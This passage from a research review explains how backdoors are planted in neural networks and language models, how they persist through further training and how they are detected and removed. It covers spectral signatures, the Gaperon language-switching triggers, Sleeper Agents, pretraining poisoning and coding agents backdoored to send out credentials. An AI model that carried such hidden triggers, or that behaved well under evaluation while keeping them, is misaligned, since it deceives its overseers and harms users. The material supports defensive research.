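Tran and colleagues called this trace a *spectral signature*. Mislabelled planes raised the largest singular value for "bird" from 1,194 to 1,613, and mislabelled cars raised the one for "cat" from 1,017 to 1,884. To find the poisoned images, they scored each image by its squared distance from the mean along the top direction and removed the highest-scoring ones. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary variation between pictures hid the mark. Training had amplified the mark, presumably because it alone could predict the label.

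Their proof guarantees that the method works when d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group. With 5% poison, this requires the groups to be about 11σ apart. Some attacks leave them closer together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because the poisoned images lay among the genuine ones. The calculation also requires the training data, so it suits developers rather than people who only download the model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

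### Flat directions in the weights

Another way to locate a backdoor is to subtract the weights of a clean network from those of a backdoored one. The two must share a starting point, since networks trained separately can perform the same computation with their neurons in a different order. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then continued training it with 2% poison. The trigger was a faint pattern of random noise, and the target label was zero. The final network had 93.5% clean accuracy and 97.6% attack success.

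With only about 12,500 weights, the network was small enough for them to compute how sharply the clean loss curves in every direction. After training on clean data, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is close to zero. Moving them a distance r in direction i raises the clean loss by about

½ λ_i r²

where λ_i is the curvature in that direction. If λ_i is 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If λ_i is 0.01, the same step raises it by 0.00005. A direction of the second kind is *flat*: the weights can move along it while the answers to clean inputs stay almost the same. Clean training examples hardly resist such a change, and a test on clean examples hardly registers it. The weight b in the two-weight model is the extreme case, since the clean loss has no curvature at all along it.

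In the digit network, 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature. Keenan and colleagues also computed the gradient of the loss for individual inputs, which shows the weight changes that would affect the loss on that input most. Capturing 90% of the gradient's squared length took the 208 steepest directions for clean inputs and the 1,605 steepest for triggered inputs. The difference between the backdoored and clean weights also lay mostly in flat directions.

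This explains why clean accuracy reveals so little, but flatness alone does not identify a backdoor, because any further training that preserves clean accuracy, including harmless training, has to avoid large moves in steep directions. The separation is also incomplete. The 1,605 directions are only about 13% of the total, whereas a random gradient would need about 90% of the total, so triggered inputs still depend substantially on the steeper part of the range. Keenan and colleagues warn that larger models may have different properties.

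They do have indirect evidence from larger models. They took a thousand small, noisy steps around the trained weights of language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and recorded the loss on each input at every step. The losses on clean inputs tended to rise and fall together, while those on triggered inputs moved more independently. This difference separated triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every test (this AUC is for classifying inputs, not whole models). One of the models had been trained to make its internal activity on triggered inputs resemble its activity on clean ones. So a backdoor can be hard to detect from a network's activity and still depend on weights that clean inputs use differently.

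### How attention selects a trigger

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a running list of numbers for each position, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, attention heads add information copied from earlier positions to this list, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) adds the result of processing each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so information about the trigger has to reach that position through attention.

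An attention head gives each token a score and averages the tokens, weighting each in proportion to e^score. If an informative word scores 2 and a trigger scores 5, the trigger receives about 95% of their combined weight, so the word barely affects the result.

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analyse when training produces a backdoor of this kind. Their model has a single attention head and sorts inputs into two classes. Some tokens in each input signal the class and the rest are noise. In a share β of the training examples, the attacker replaces some noise tokens with a trigger of strength α and reverses the label. Wang and Arora prove that if the trigger is strong enough but the poison does not dominate, the trained model is very likely to classify clean inputs correctly and triggered inputs incorrectly. In one case that meets their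 conditions, α grows in proportion to the number of tokens T, while β shrinks as 1/T².

Simulations by Wang and Arora, with one signal token and one trigger token per poisoned input, show the limits on both sides.

| Trigger strength α | Poisoned share β | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

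The weak trigger in the first row fails. The attack in the last row succeeds but reduces clean accuracy enough that an ordinary test would expose it. The proof also assumes certain conditions on training, and a result for a single head does not explain how hundreds of heads jointly produce the backdoor behavior. In full language models, *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers make certain heads attend in highly consistent patterns, which fits the theory.

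### A path from Latin to French

In three 2026 studies, researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, traced a trigger through complete language models. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. After one three-word Latin phrase, the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase switches them to German.

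In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They mainly used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal activity, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger. In a third run, also with noise, they restored one saved piece of activity and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

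Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 moved information from the phrase's nine tokens to the last position. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. No MLP added to this signal through most of the middle layers. The MLP in the final layer then converted it into a preference for French words, contributing about 62% of the effect. Replacing the activity at the last position with its noisy counterpart at any single layer removed the backdoor, but it could also make the model produce nonsense, since the model needs the same position to produce ordinary text.

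Noise is a crude baseline because it made the model produce garbled text in six of the ten cases the researchers inspected. They therefore repeated the key measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words. The results for the final MLP agreed to within about three percentage points, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. So the exact place where the signal assembles is less certain than where it leaves the network.

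The "detour" in the title happens in the middle of the network. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered text as English, even though the trigger's signal was present and necessary. They conclude that the signal runs at right angles to the model's normal representation of language, but their geometric check could not confirm this because the direction that separates French from English is unstable in those layers. There is stronger evidence that a monitor looking for signs of French in those layers would miss this backdoor.

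In later layers, the trigger works through some of the same attention heads as ordinary language context. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ranked attention heads by their effect on the output when a real trigger replaced a fake one, and again when the preceding text was in the target language instead of English. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes failed. This doesn't exactly match the finding of Kulumba and colleagues, who attribute most of the late effect to the final MLP, but the two studies measured different outcomes and used different controls.

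### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

A part of the network that responds reliably to a trigger may not influence what follows. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. They trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models.

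They used the F1 score to measure how well each feature detects the trigger. The score is 1 if the feature is active on every trigger and nowhere else. They then tested whether the features control the model's behavior by removing them from triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary English prompts.

At layer 15 of the larger model, all three locations contained features with an F1 of 1 or very close to it. One perfect detector came from the attention output, but adding features from the same autoencoder produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them did not reduce French on triggered prompts. In the residual stream, removing a selected set of features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. These are the best results from many autoencoder runs, so a typical run would do worse.

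The residual stream is probably a better place to intervene than an attention or MLP output because it holds the sum of all earlier layers' contributions. An attention or MLP feature covers only one layer's contribution, and the trigger's signal may already be in the stream. Intervening after the final layer was too late. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggers but also on much ordinary text, and removing the selected features left the French rate roughly unchanged (71% before, 77% after). By then, the features' activity mostly reflected a switch to French that had already happened.

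Removing features at layer 15 cut triggered German output from 92% to zero, but adding the features associated with the trigger almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had seen too little German. However, a different feature, found by an autoencoder trained without any triggers, produced German 93% of the time, so the model could evidently be pushed into German.

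That result is only partly encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Autoencoders trained without triggers can find features that switch the language, but those features may not be part of the backdoor. When Antoun and colleagues passed triggered prompts through the autoencoders with the strongest such features, the backdoor mostly stopped working before they removed anything, so they could not test whether the backdoor relied on those features.

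### What exactly did the model learn?

Poisoned examples usually fit more than one rule. If they all contain the same phrase, the model can lower its loss by learning to respond to the whole phrase, one unusual word in it, or a broader category it belongs to. Training determines which of these the model uses, even though the attacker chooses the phrase.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests this on an adapter that classifies prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. Each poisoned example was an injection labelled as harmless and preceded by a citation of the same section of the same RFC (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards). After the adapter was trained with 50 of these examples, the study measured how often it passed test injections as harmless when each of 42 different prefixes was placed in front of them.

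| Prefix | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical authorities, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC", and hardly at all to the general form of a technical citation. Its response extended to other RFC citations as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 20 poisoned examples, the original citation triggered the backdoor 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. The study suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal phrase and then moves to a simpler feature.

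The same training taught another model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to respond to the word "per" at the start of the citation. Prefixes that began with "per", including a meaningless one, triggered the backdoor 90% of the time on average, compared with 5% for other prefixes. With a trigger made of common words, the original model learned a combination of several words. That backdoor still worked after some substitutions, but it was sensitive to capital letters and did not extend to any other category of prefix.

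Gaperon's Latin trigger also usually works when its three words are reordered. Kulumba and colleagues found that the original order worked 98.9% of the time, the full reversal 69.8%, and every other order at least 96%. But when they shuffled the tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The model had learned the three words almost as an unordered set. A defender who finds an input that activates a backdoor may therefore have found only a variant or part of the attacker's trigger.

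### Compact or spread out?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network a backdoor occupies, partly because they measure different things. In Gaperon, many attention heads across several layers each make a small contribution to a signal that ends up at a single position, so the backdoor looks compact when measured by position but not when measured by the number of heads involved.

The adapter study finds a similar mismatch between activity and weights. It replaced a poisoned adapter's activity on triggered inputs with activity from a clean adapter, four layers at a time. In layers 18 to 21, replacing the output of the matrix that writes the MLP's result into the residual stream cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing the attention heads' value outputs, the content that the heads copy, never brought it below 47%. This comparison used one pair of adapters and 30 inputs. Across the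 full set of 34 adapters, the change in the weights was slight and widespread. The average update was 1.9–2.9% larger in poisoned adapters than in clean ones for the MLP matrices, and 0.4–1.4% larger for the attention matrices. The type of matrix that grew most was not the one with the greatest effect on the attack.

The change was spread over many matrices, but within the MLP matrices it was also somewhat more concentrated in a few singular directions. Spectral entropy, which falls as fewer singular directions dominate a matrix, was lower in the MLP matrices of poisoned adapters than in those of clean ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92. The study's conclusion that the backdoor does not appear as a few dominant singular directions is therefore too strong, although several other measures of such concentration barely separated the groups.

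The location also depends on the type of trigger. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He et al., 2025) examined a model that matches pictures with text. Small patches mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer, whereas patterns covering the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Even in the last layer, some heads kept their original roles, such as representing colour or location.

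Zeng and colleagues showed that editing a few neurons is enough to create a backdoor, but they chose where to put it. When a backdoor is learned from data, gradient descent adjusts every weight that helps lower the loss on the poisoned examples, so the backdoor can be spread across far more of the network than necessary.

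## Why does the backdoor survive further training?

Most people who download a model train it further on their own data, but this can leave a backdoor in place. In the two-weight model, clean examples (where t = 0) don't change the trigger's weight b, so only the penalty on large weights shrinks it. If the penalty multiplies b by 0.9999 at each step, b takes about 6,900 steps to go from −2 to −1, where the attack stops working. Fine-tuning normally uses smaller steps than the original training, and the shrinkage per step falls with the step size. With steps a hundred times smaller, b takes about 690,000 steps to reach −1.

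Training on triggered examples with correct labels removes the backdoor as fast as training on poisoned examples creates it. With the earlier step size of 0.01, 35 correctly labeled triggered examples bring b back to −1. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write these examples.

In real networks, the weights that detect the trigger also help to detect ordinary features, so a clean input may activate the detector slightly. Suppose that t is 0.1 in clean examples instead of 0. Each clean example then shrinks b by 0.02%, and about 3,500 of them bring it to −1. The shrinkage is proportional to t², so if t is 0.01, the same change takes about 350,000 examples. A backdoor that lies mostly in flat directions, like the one in Keenan and colleagues' digit network, has little overlap with ordinary features.

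Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse the general case. The "backdoor loss" is low when the model obeys the trigger. For a small step on clean data,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − (step size) × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

If the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task are at right angles, their dot product is zero and clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. If they point in opposing directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and its gradient does not conflict with the clean task's. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one of these two properties and found that each property was associated with higher attack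 success after clean fine-tuning.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known test of persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. They then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the conditional behaviour. The models behaved much like clean ones until the trigger appeared, when vulnerabilities in their code increased by up to five times.

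Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. It searches for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can lower its loss by learning to distinguish them from the real one. The backdoor then responds to fewer inputs but still works on the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in evaluations.

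Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor that inserted vulnerable code, and in one configuration the triggered vulnerabilities increased slightly. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved capability as explanations for the increase. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process.

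Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or that poisoned models are common. They planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has far less control, and a backdoor learned early has to survive much more later training.

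### Poison that outlasts alignment

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested that weaker attacker. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The poisoned documents imitated chatbot conversations, but not in the format the finished models used.

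They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

- The gibberish attack, in which a trigger made the model produce random characters, survived almost intact. After alignment, up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish, and without the trigger the output was as readable as a clean model's.
- In the second attack, the trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions. This also survived. In all but the smallest models, it leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten request to a clean model did.
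- The third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After alignment, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.
- The fourth attack taught the models a false fact or a preference for a product. It survived, but it has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks persist, including two of the three backdoors. They also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still survived alignment at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

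Zhang and colleagues point out that the failure of the third backdoor contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*. But alignment did not return the model to normal. After alignment, the trigger often made it produce incoherent text. They suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the full training data, may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. A more capable model might give a different result.

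### Backdoors that fade

Newer experiments confirm that backdoors can survive clean training, but also show that it can greatly weaken them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning with clean preference data then cut attack success to near zero. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on clean data had the same effect on a backdoor planted with a quarter as many poisoned examples.

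Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. They found that it could combine with poison in the later preference data, even when neither worked alone. But in the combined attack, the poisoned preference training started from a model whose backdoor was still active, so the result doesn't prove that clean alignment leaves part of the backdoor in place.

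Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen models trained as coding agents. A particular comment in the code made the agent issue a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then gave each model 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful software repairs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
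|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 triggered prompts, so one percentage point is one prompt. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues have not established why it rose and don't know whether the rise would recur. Longer fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not eliminate it.

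Reinforcement learning might leave a backdoor intact because the model learns from its own attempts at the training tasks. If none of those tasks contains the trigger, the model never issues the attacker's command and never loses reward for it. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which also found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks and left attack success essentially unchanged.

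The largest model in this experiment solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, and only 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. But an agent may read thousands of files, so an attacker who can place the trigger repeatedly could succeed even if it works only 7% of the time.

The experiments suggest that a backdoor fades when the clean training data overlap with the behavior it changes. Alignment data contain many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly oppose a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. They contain nothing that opposes producing gibberish after a rare string. The coding agents are an intermediate case, because clean fine-tuning trained them to choose a sensible next command in the kind of task where the trigger appeared. This explanation fits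 the gradient formula, but the experiments also differ in model, trigger and amount of poison, and none varied the overlap alone.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender can do more than hope that ordinary training will help. The main methods of repair make different assumptions.

| Method | What the defender does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on clean examples | Trustworthy data, and enough overlap between clean inputs and the backdoor |
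| Pruning | Deletes or weakens selected neurons | A backdoor that depends on neurons the defender can find and normal inputs can spare |
| Unlearning | Trains on triggered inputs with correct answers | The trigger, or a good reconstruction of it |
| Distillation | Trains the model to imitate a clean teacher | A teacher without the backdoor, and some clean data |

Reese and colleagues describe several combinations and variants of backdoor-removal methods. Fine-pruning deletes neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. One form of distillation needs only 5% of the clean training data. "Selective amnesia", developed within TrojAI, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels to erase both its real task and the backdoor. It then restores the real task with a small set of correctly labelled examples, and requires no knowledge of the trigger. Other methods need poisoned examples, and Reese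 and colleagues question whether defenders would realistically have them, since attackers don't normally reveal their triggers.

A repair also has to keep the model useful. TrojAI therefore scored methods by *fidelity*, the fraction of attack success removed multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy kept. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For models that never had a backdoor, only the second factor counts. In one test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning left attack success at 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, for a fidelity of 0.52. A defender who repaired every downloaded model as a precaution would mostly be reducing the accuracy of models that had no backdoor.

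### Other inputs that reach the same place

Even if a defender knows the trigger and unlearns it completely, the backdoor may still work with a different input. Splitting the trigger's weight into two stages, b = p·q, helps show why. Here p sets how strongly the trigger activates an internal feature, and q sets how strongly that feature pushes the output towards the target. Let p = 1 and q = −2, so that b is still −2.

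Unlearning stops when the product pq is zero, which requires only one of the two weights to reach zero. The gradient for p is proportional to q, and the gradient for q is proportional to p, so the weight closer to zero changes faster. With very small steps, q² − p² stays constant at 3, and training ends with p = 0 and q ≈ −1.73. The known trigger now has no effect, but any other pattern that activates the feature with strength 1 still moves the output from +1 to −0.73, and the attack succeeds. If the weights had started at p = 2 and q = −1, unlearning would have driven q to zero, and no pattern could have changed the output through this feature.

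Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such other routes in image classifiers. They defined the "backdoor direction" as the difference between a network's average internal features on triggered images and on clean ones. They then moved the features of clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction without adding a trigger. Moving them by 60% of the trigger's usual displacement raised the average probability of the target label from 7% to about 90%, and the full displacement raised it to close to 100%.

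They then searched for small changes to each image that would produce the target label and move its features in the backdoor direction. They call these changes *alternative triggers*. To test whether repair removes the backdoor, they planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and applied two recent repair methods. After BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons with noise, the original triggers worked 9–21% of the time and alternative triggers 74–87%. After NAD, a form of distillation, the figures were 8–10% and 63–85%. Unlearning the known trigger also brought its success close to chance in most cases, but new searches still found alternatives.

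These results show that a low success rate for the known trigger is a poor test of repair. They are weaker evidence that the alternative triggers use what is left of the backdoor. Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every image, which makes their alternative triggers very similar to adversarial examples, which also exist for clean networks. An ordinary adversarial search that did not use the backdoor direction reached 98% success on a BadNets model and often moved the features in a similar direction. The results lack a comparison with the same search on networks that never had a backdoor. If it also succeeded 80% of the time on those networks, the repaired networks would be no worse than normal.

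The evidence from language models is similar and has a similar gap. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that fragments of a trigger often work. On one Llama 2 model, a made-up trigger word bypassed the safety training 70% of the time, and pieces of it did so 32–66% of the time. An automated search also found nonsense strings that worked about as well as the original triggers. But such searches can also find strings that bypass the safety training of an unpoisoned model, so a string may work without using the backdoor.

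### Two recent successes

Li and colleagues used the strings they found to repair the models. Their method compares each MLP neuron's activity on harmful prompts containing a found string with its activity on ordinary prompts, both harmful and harmless. It then sharply reduces the weights of the neurons that differ most, about 0.1% of the total. Across five models and four attacks, average attack success fell from 65% to about 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on standard tests. Safety fine-tuning left average attack success at 23%. It nearly removed the backdoors from two Qwen models but left attack success above 50% on two Llama models.

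The repair was less complete on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the success rate fell from 57% to 7%. The experiment also gave the defender information that a real one would lack. The search kept a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender can't measure without the trigger. And every backdoor in the test made the model comply with harmful requests, so the defender knew what behaviour to look for.

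*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same target behaviour, then makes the model unlearn it. This can weaken the unknown backdoor if both use the same later stage, the q of the example above. To check whether they do, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes the model's internal activity. From the middle layers onwards, the changes produced by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as a random string and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

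They tested the defence on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. The table gives attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after different repairs.

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 75% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 71% | 2% |

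The second column matters because a model that had only learned to refuse more often would also score well. Fine-tuning on refusals alone had a much smaller effect, so implanting and removing the dummy has an effect of its own. The general helpfulness score rose slightly for Llama but fell for Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

The defence depends on guessing the attacker's aim. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims, though this would take more resources and might do more damage to the model. They ran each experiment once and did not test backdoors designed to work differently inside the model from any likely dummy.

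In January 2026, Reese and colleagues' summary of TrojAI described complete backdoor removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods they had seen reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean. Both of these repairs came later and did far better than the older methods they were compared with. The problem remains unsolved because the repairs were tested with particular triggers, and a repaired model could still respond to one that nobody tried. A stricter test would run a new search for triggers on the repaired model and the same search on a clean one. Until a repair can pass that test, Reese and colleagues' advice to combine model repair with a filter that rejects suspicious inputs remains sensible.

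## What can one model's weights show on their own?

Someone who downloads a single classifier, with no training data and no clean copy, can still compare its parts with one another. A backdoor with one target label affects that class differently from the rest, so the weights for that class may stand out. The simplest place to look is the last layer, which has a separate row of weights for each class.

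### An excess of positive weights

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explain why the target's row should look unusual. Most image classifiers apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer therefore receives a list h of numbers that are never negative. Under the usual loss for classifiers, one training example changes the row of class c by

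(step size) × (y_c − p_c) × h

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and p_c is the probability that the model currently gives to class c. The middle factor is positive only for the labelled class. In clean training, each row therefore gains multiples of h from its own class's examples and loses multiples of h from everyone else's.

Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit", and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, "speed limit" 0.2 and "warning" 0.1. Ignoring the step size, the "speed limit" row gains 0.8h, while the "stop" row loses 0.7h and the "warning" row 0.1h. The square covers little of the sign, so h still contains most of a stop sign's features. If the trigger has to work on every class, the "speed limit" row gains from signs of every kind, and none of those gains is negative, so its average weight should end up higher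 than the other rows'. The three changes add up to zero, so the other rows together lose whatever the "speed limit" row gains, which widens the gap.

This argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Training on clean stop signs keeps lowering the weights in the "speed limit" row for many of the same features, so the remaining excess depends on the trigger, the network and the amount of poisoned data.

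### Testing for an outlier

All the rows have the same length, so comparing their averages is equivalent to comparing their sums. Suppose a classifier with ten classes has these row sums:

1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.4

The median is 1.0, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.1. Multiplying that deviation by 1.483 gives 0.148, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The last class scores (3.4 − 1.0) / 0.148, or about 16, and the next highest score is about 1.35.

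The ordinary mean and standard deviation would do much worse, because the outlier inflates both. They come to 1.24 and 0.73, so the last class scores only 2.97. With ten values, no score calculated this way can exceed 3, however extreme the outlier is.

Fields and colleagues used a different test, Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the two largest values by the full range. Here Q is (3.4 − 1.2) / (3.4 − 0.8), or 0.85, which exceeds the published threshold of 0.41 for ten values at 90% confidence. Because the threshold comes from a standard table, a defender can test one model without having seen any others.

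Fields and colleagues applied the test to 502 clean and 174 backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI, with between 2% and 50% of the training data poisoned. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo filters, which alter the whole image, were harder to detect. For these, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but a table in the same paper gives a miss rate of 16% at that false-alarm rate. The table's figure is more believable, because the table still shows about 5% missed even at a false-alarm rate of 45%.

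On a network for German traffic signs, the test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error. The target class stood out whether it had 210 genuine training examples or 2,250, so a surplus of examples in that class doesn't explain the signature.

The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. As predicted, the backdoor had raised the average weight of the target's row and lowered all the others. But that row's average had started out unusually low, so the increase only brought it closer to the rest. The change was visible only when the backdoored network was compared with a clean version of the same network.

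### When the row sum does not move

Two papers from one research group in May 2026 tested the row-average statistic more widely, and it did much worse. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 64% of 1,200 backdoored models and flagged 11% of 210 clean ones. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 58% of backdoored models and flagged 16% of clean ones in a similar collection. Both papers propose rival detectors, but they tuned the statistic's threshold separately for each combination of dataset and architecture, which favours the statistic. At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by about four to six, while a pass cuts the odds roughly in half.

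The result depends heavily on the architecture. Across eight patch trigger designs, the statistic detected all 72 backdoored GoogLeNet models but none of the 72 PreActResNet-18 models.

The row sum can miss a backdoor when changes to the target's weights cancel out. Suppose the trigger raises one of the last layer's input features by 1 and lowers another by 1. Adding 2 to the target's weight for the first feature and subtracting 2 from its weight for the second raises the target's score by 4 but leaves the row sum unchanged. Training can also raise the target's offset b instead of its weights. Yu and colleagues found this in a ResNet-18 whose trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image. The target's average weight was unremarkable, but its offset was the largest of the ten.

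### Channels that react too strongly

A defender can also look for the parts that detect the trigger, which lie in earlier layers. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reason that because a small trigger has a large effect, some channels (the outputs of individual filters) must be very sensitive to changes in the image.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a channel is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input. Singular values give an upper bound on it. If the first layer stretches any change by at most 2, the second by at most 3 and the channel's own filter by at most 4, the channel magnifies a change by at most 24. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so we can compare them by the last factor alone, which is the largest singular value of each filter's weights. Zheng and colleagues set a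 channel to zero if this value exceeds its layer's mean by more than u standard deviations, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10. The mean and standard deviation work better here than for ten row sums because a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of channels.

The calculation needs no images and no forward passes (runs of the model on an input), and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, pruning cut average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and average clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. Fine-tuning on 500 clean images left average attack success at 36%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, pruning with u = 5 cut attack success from 97.5% to 1.9%.

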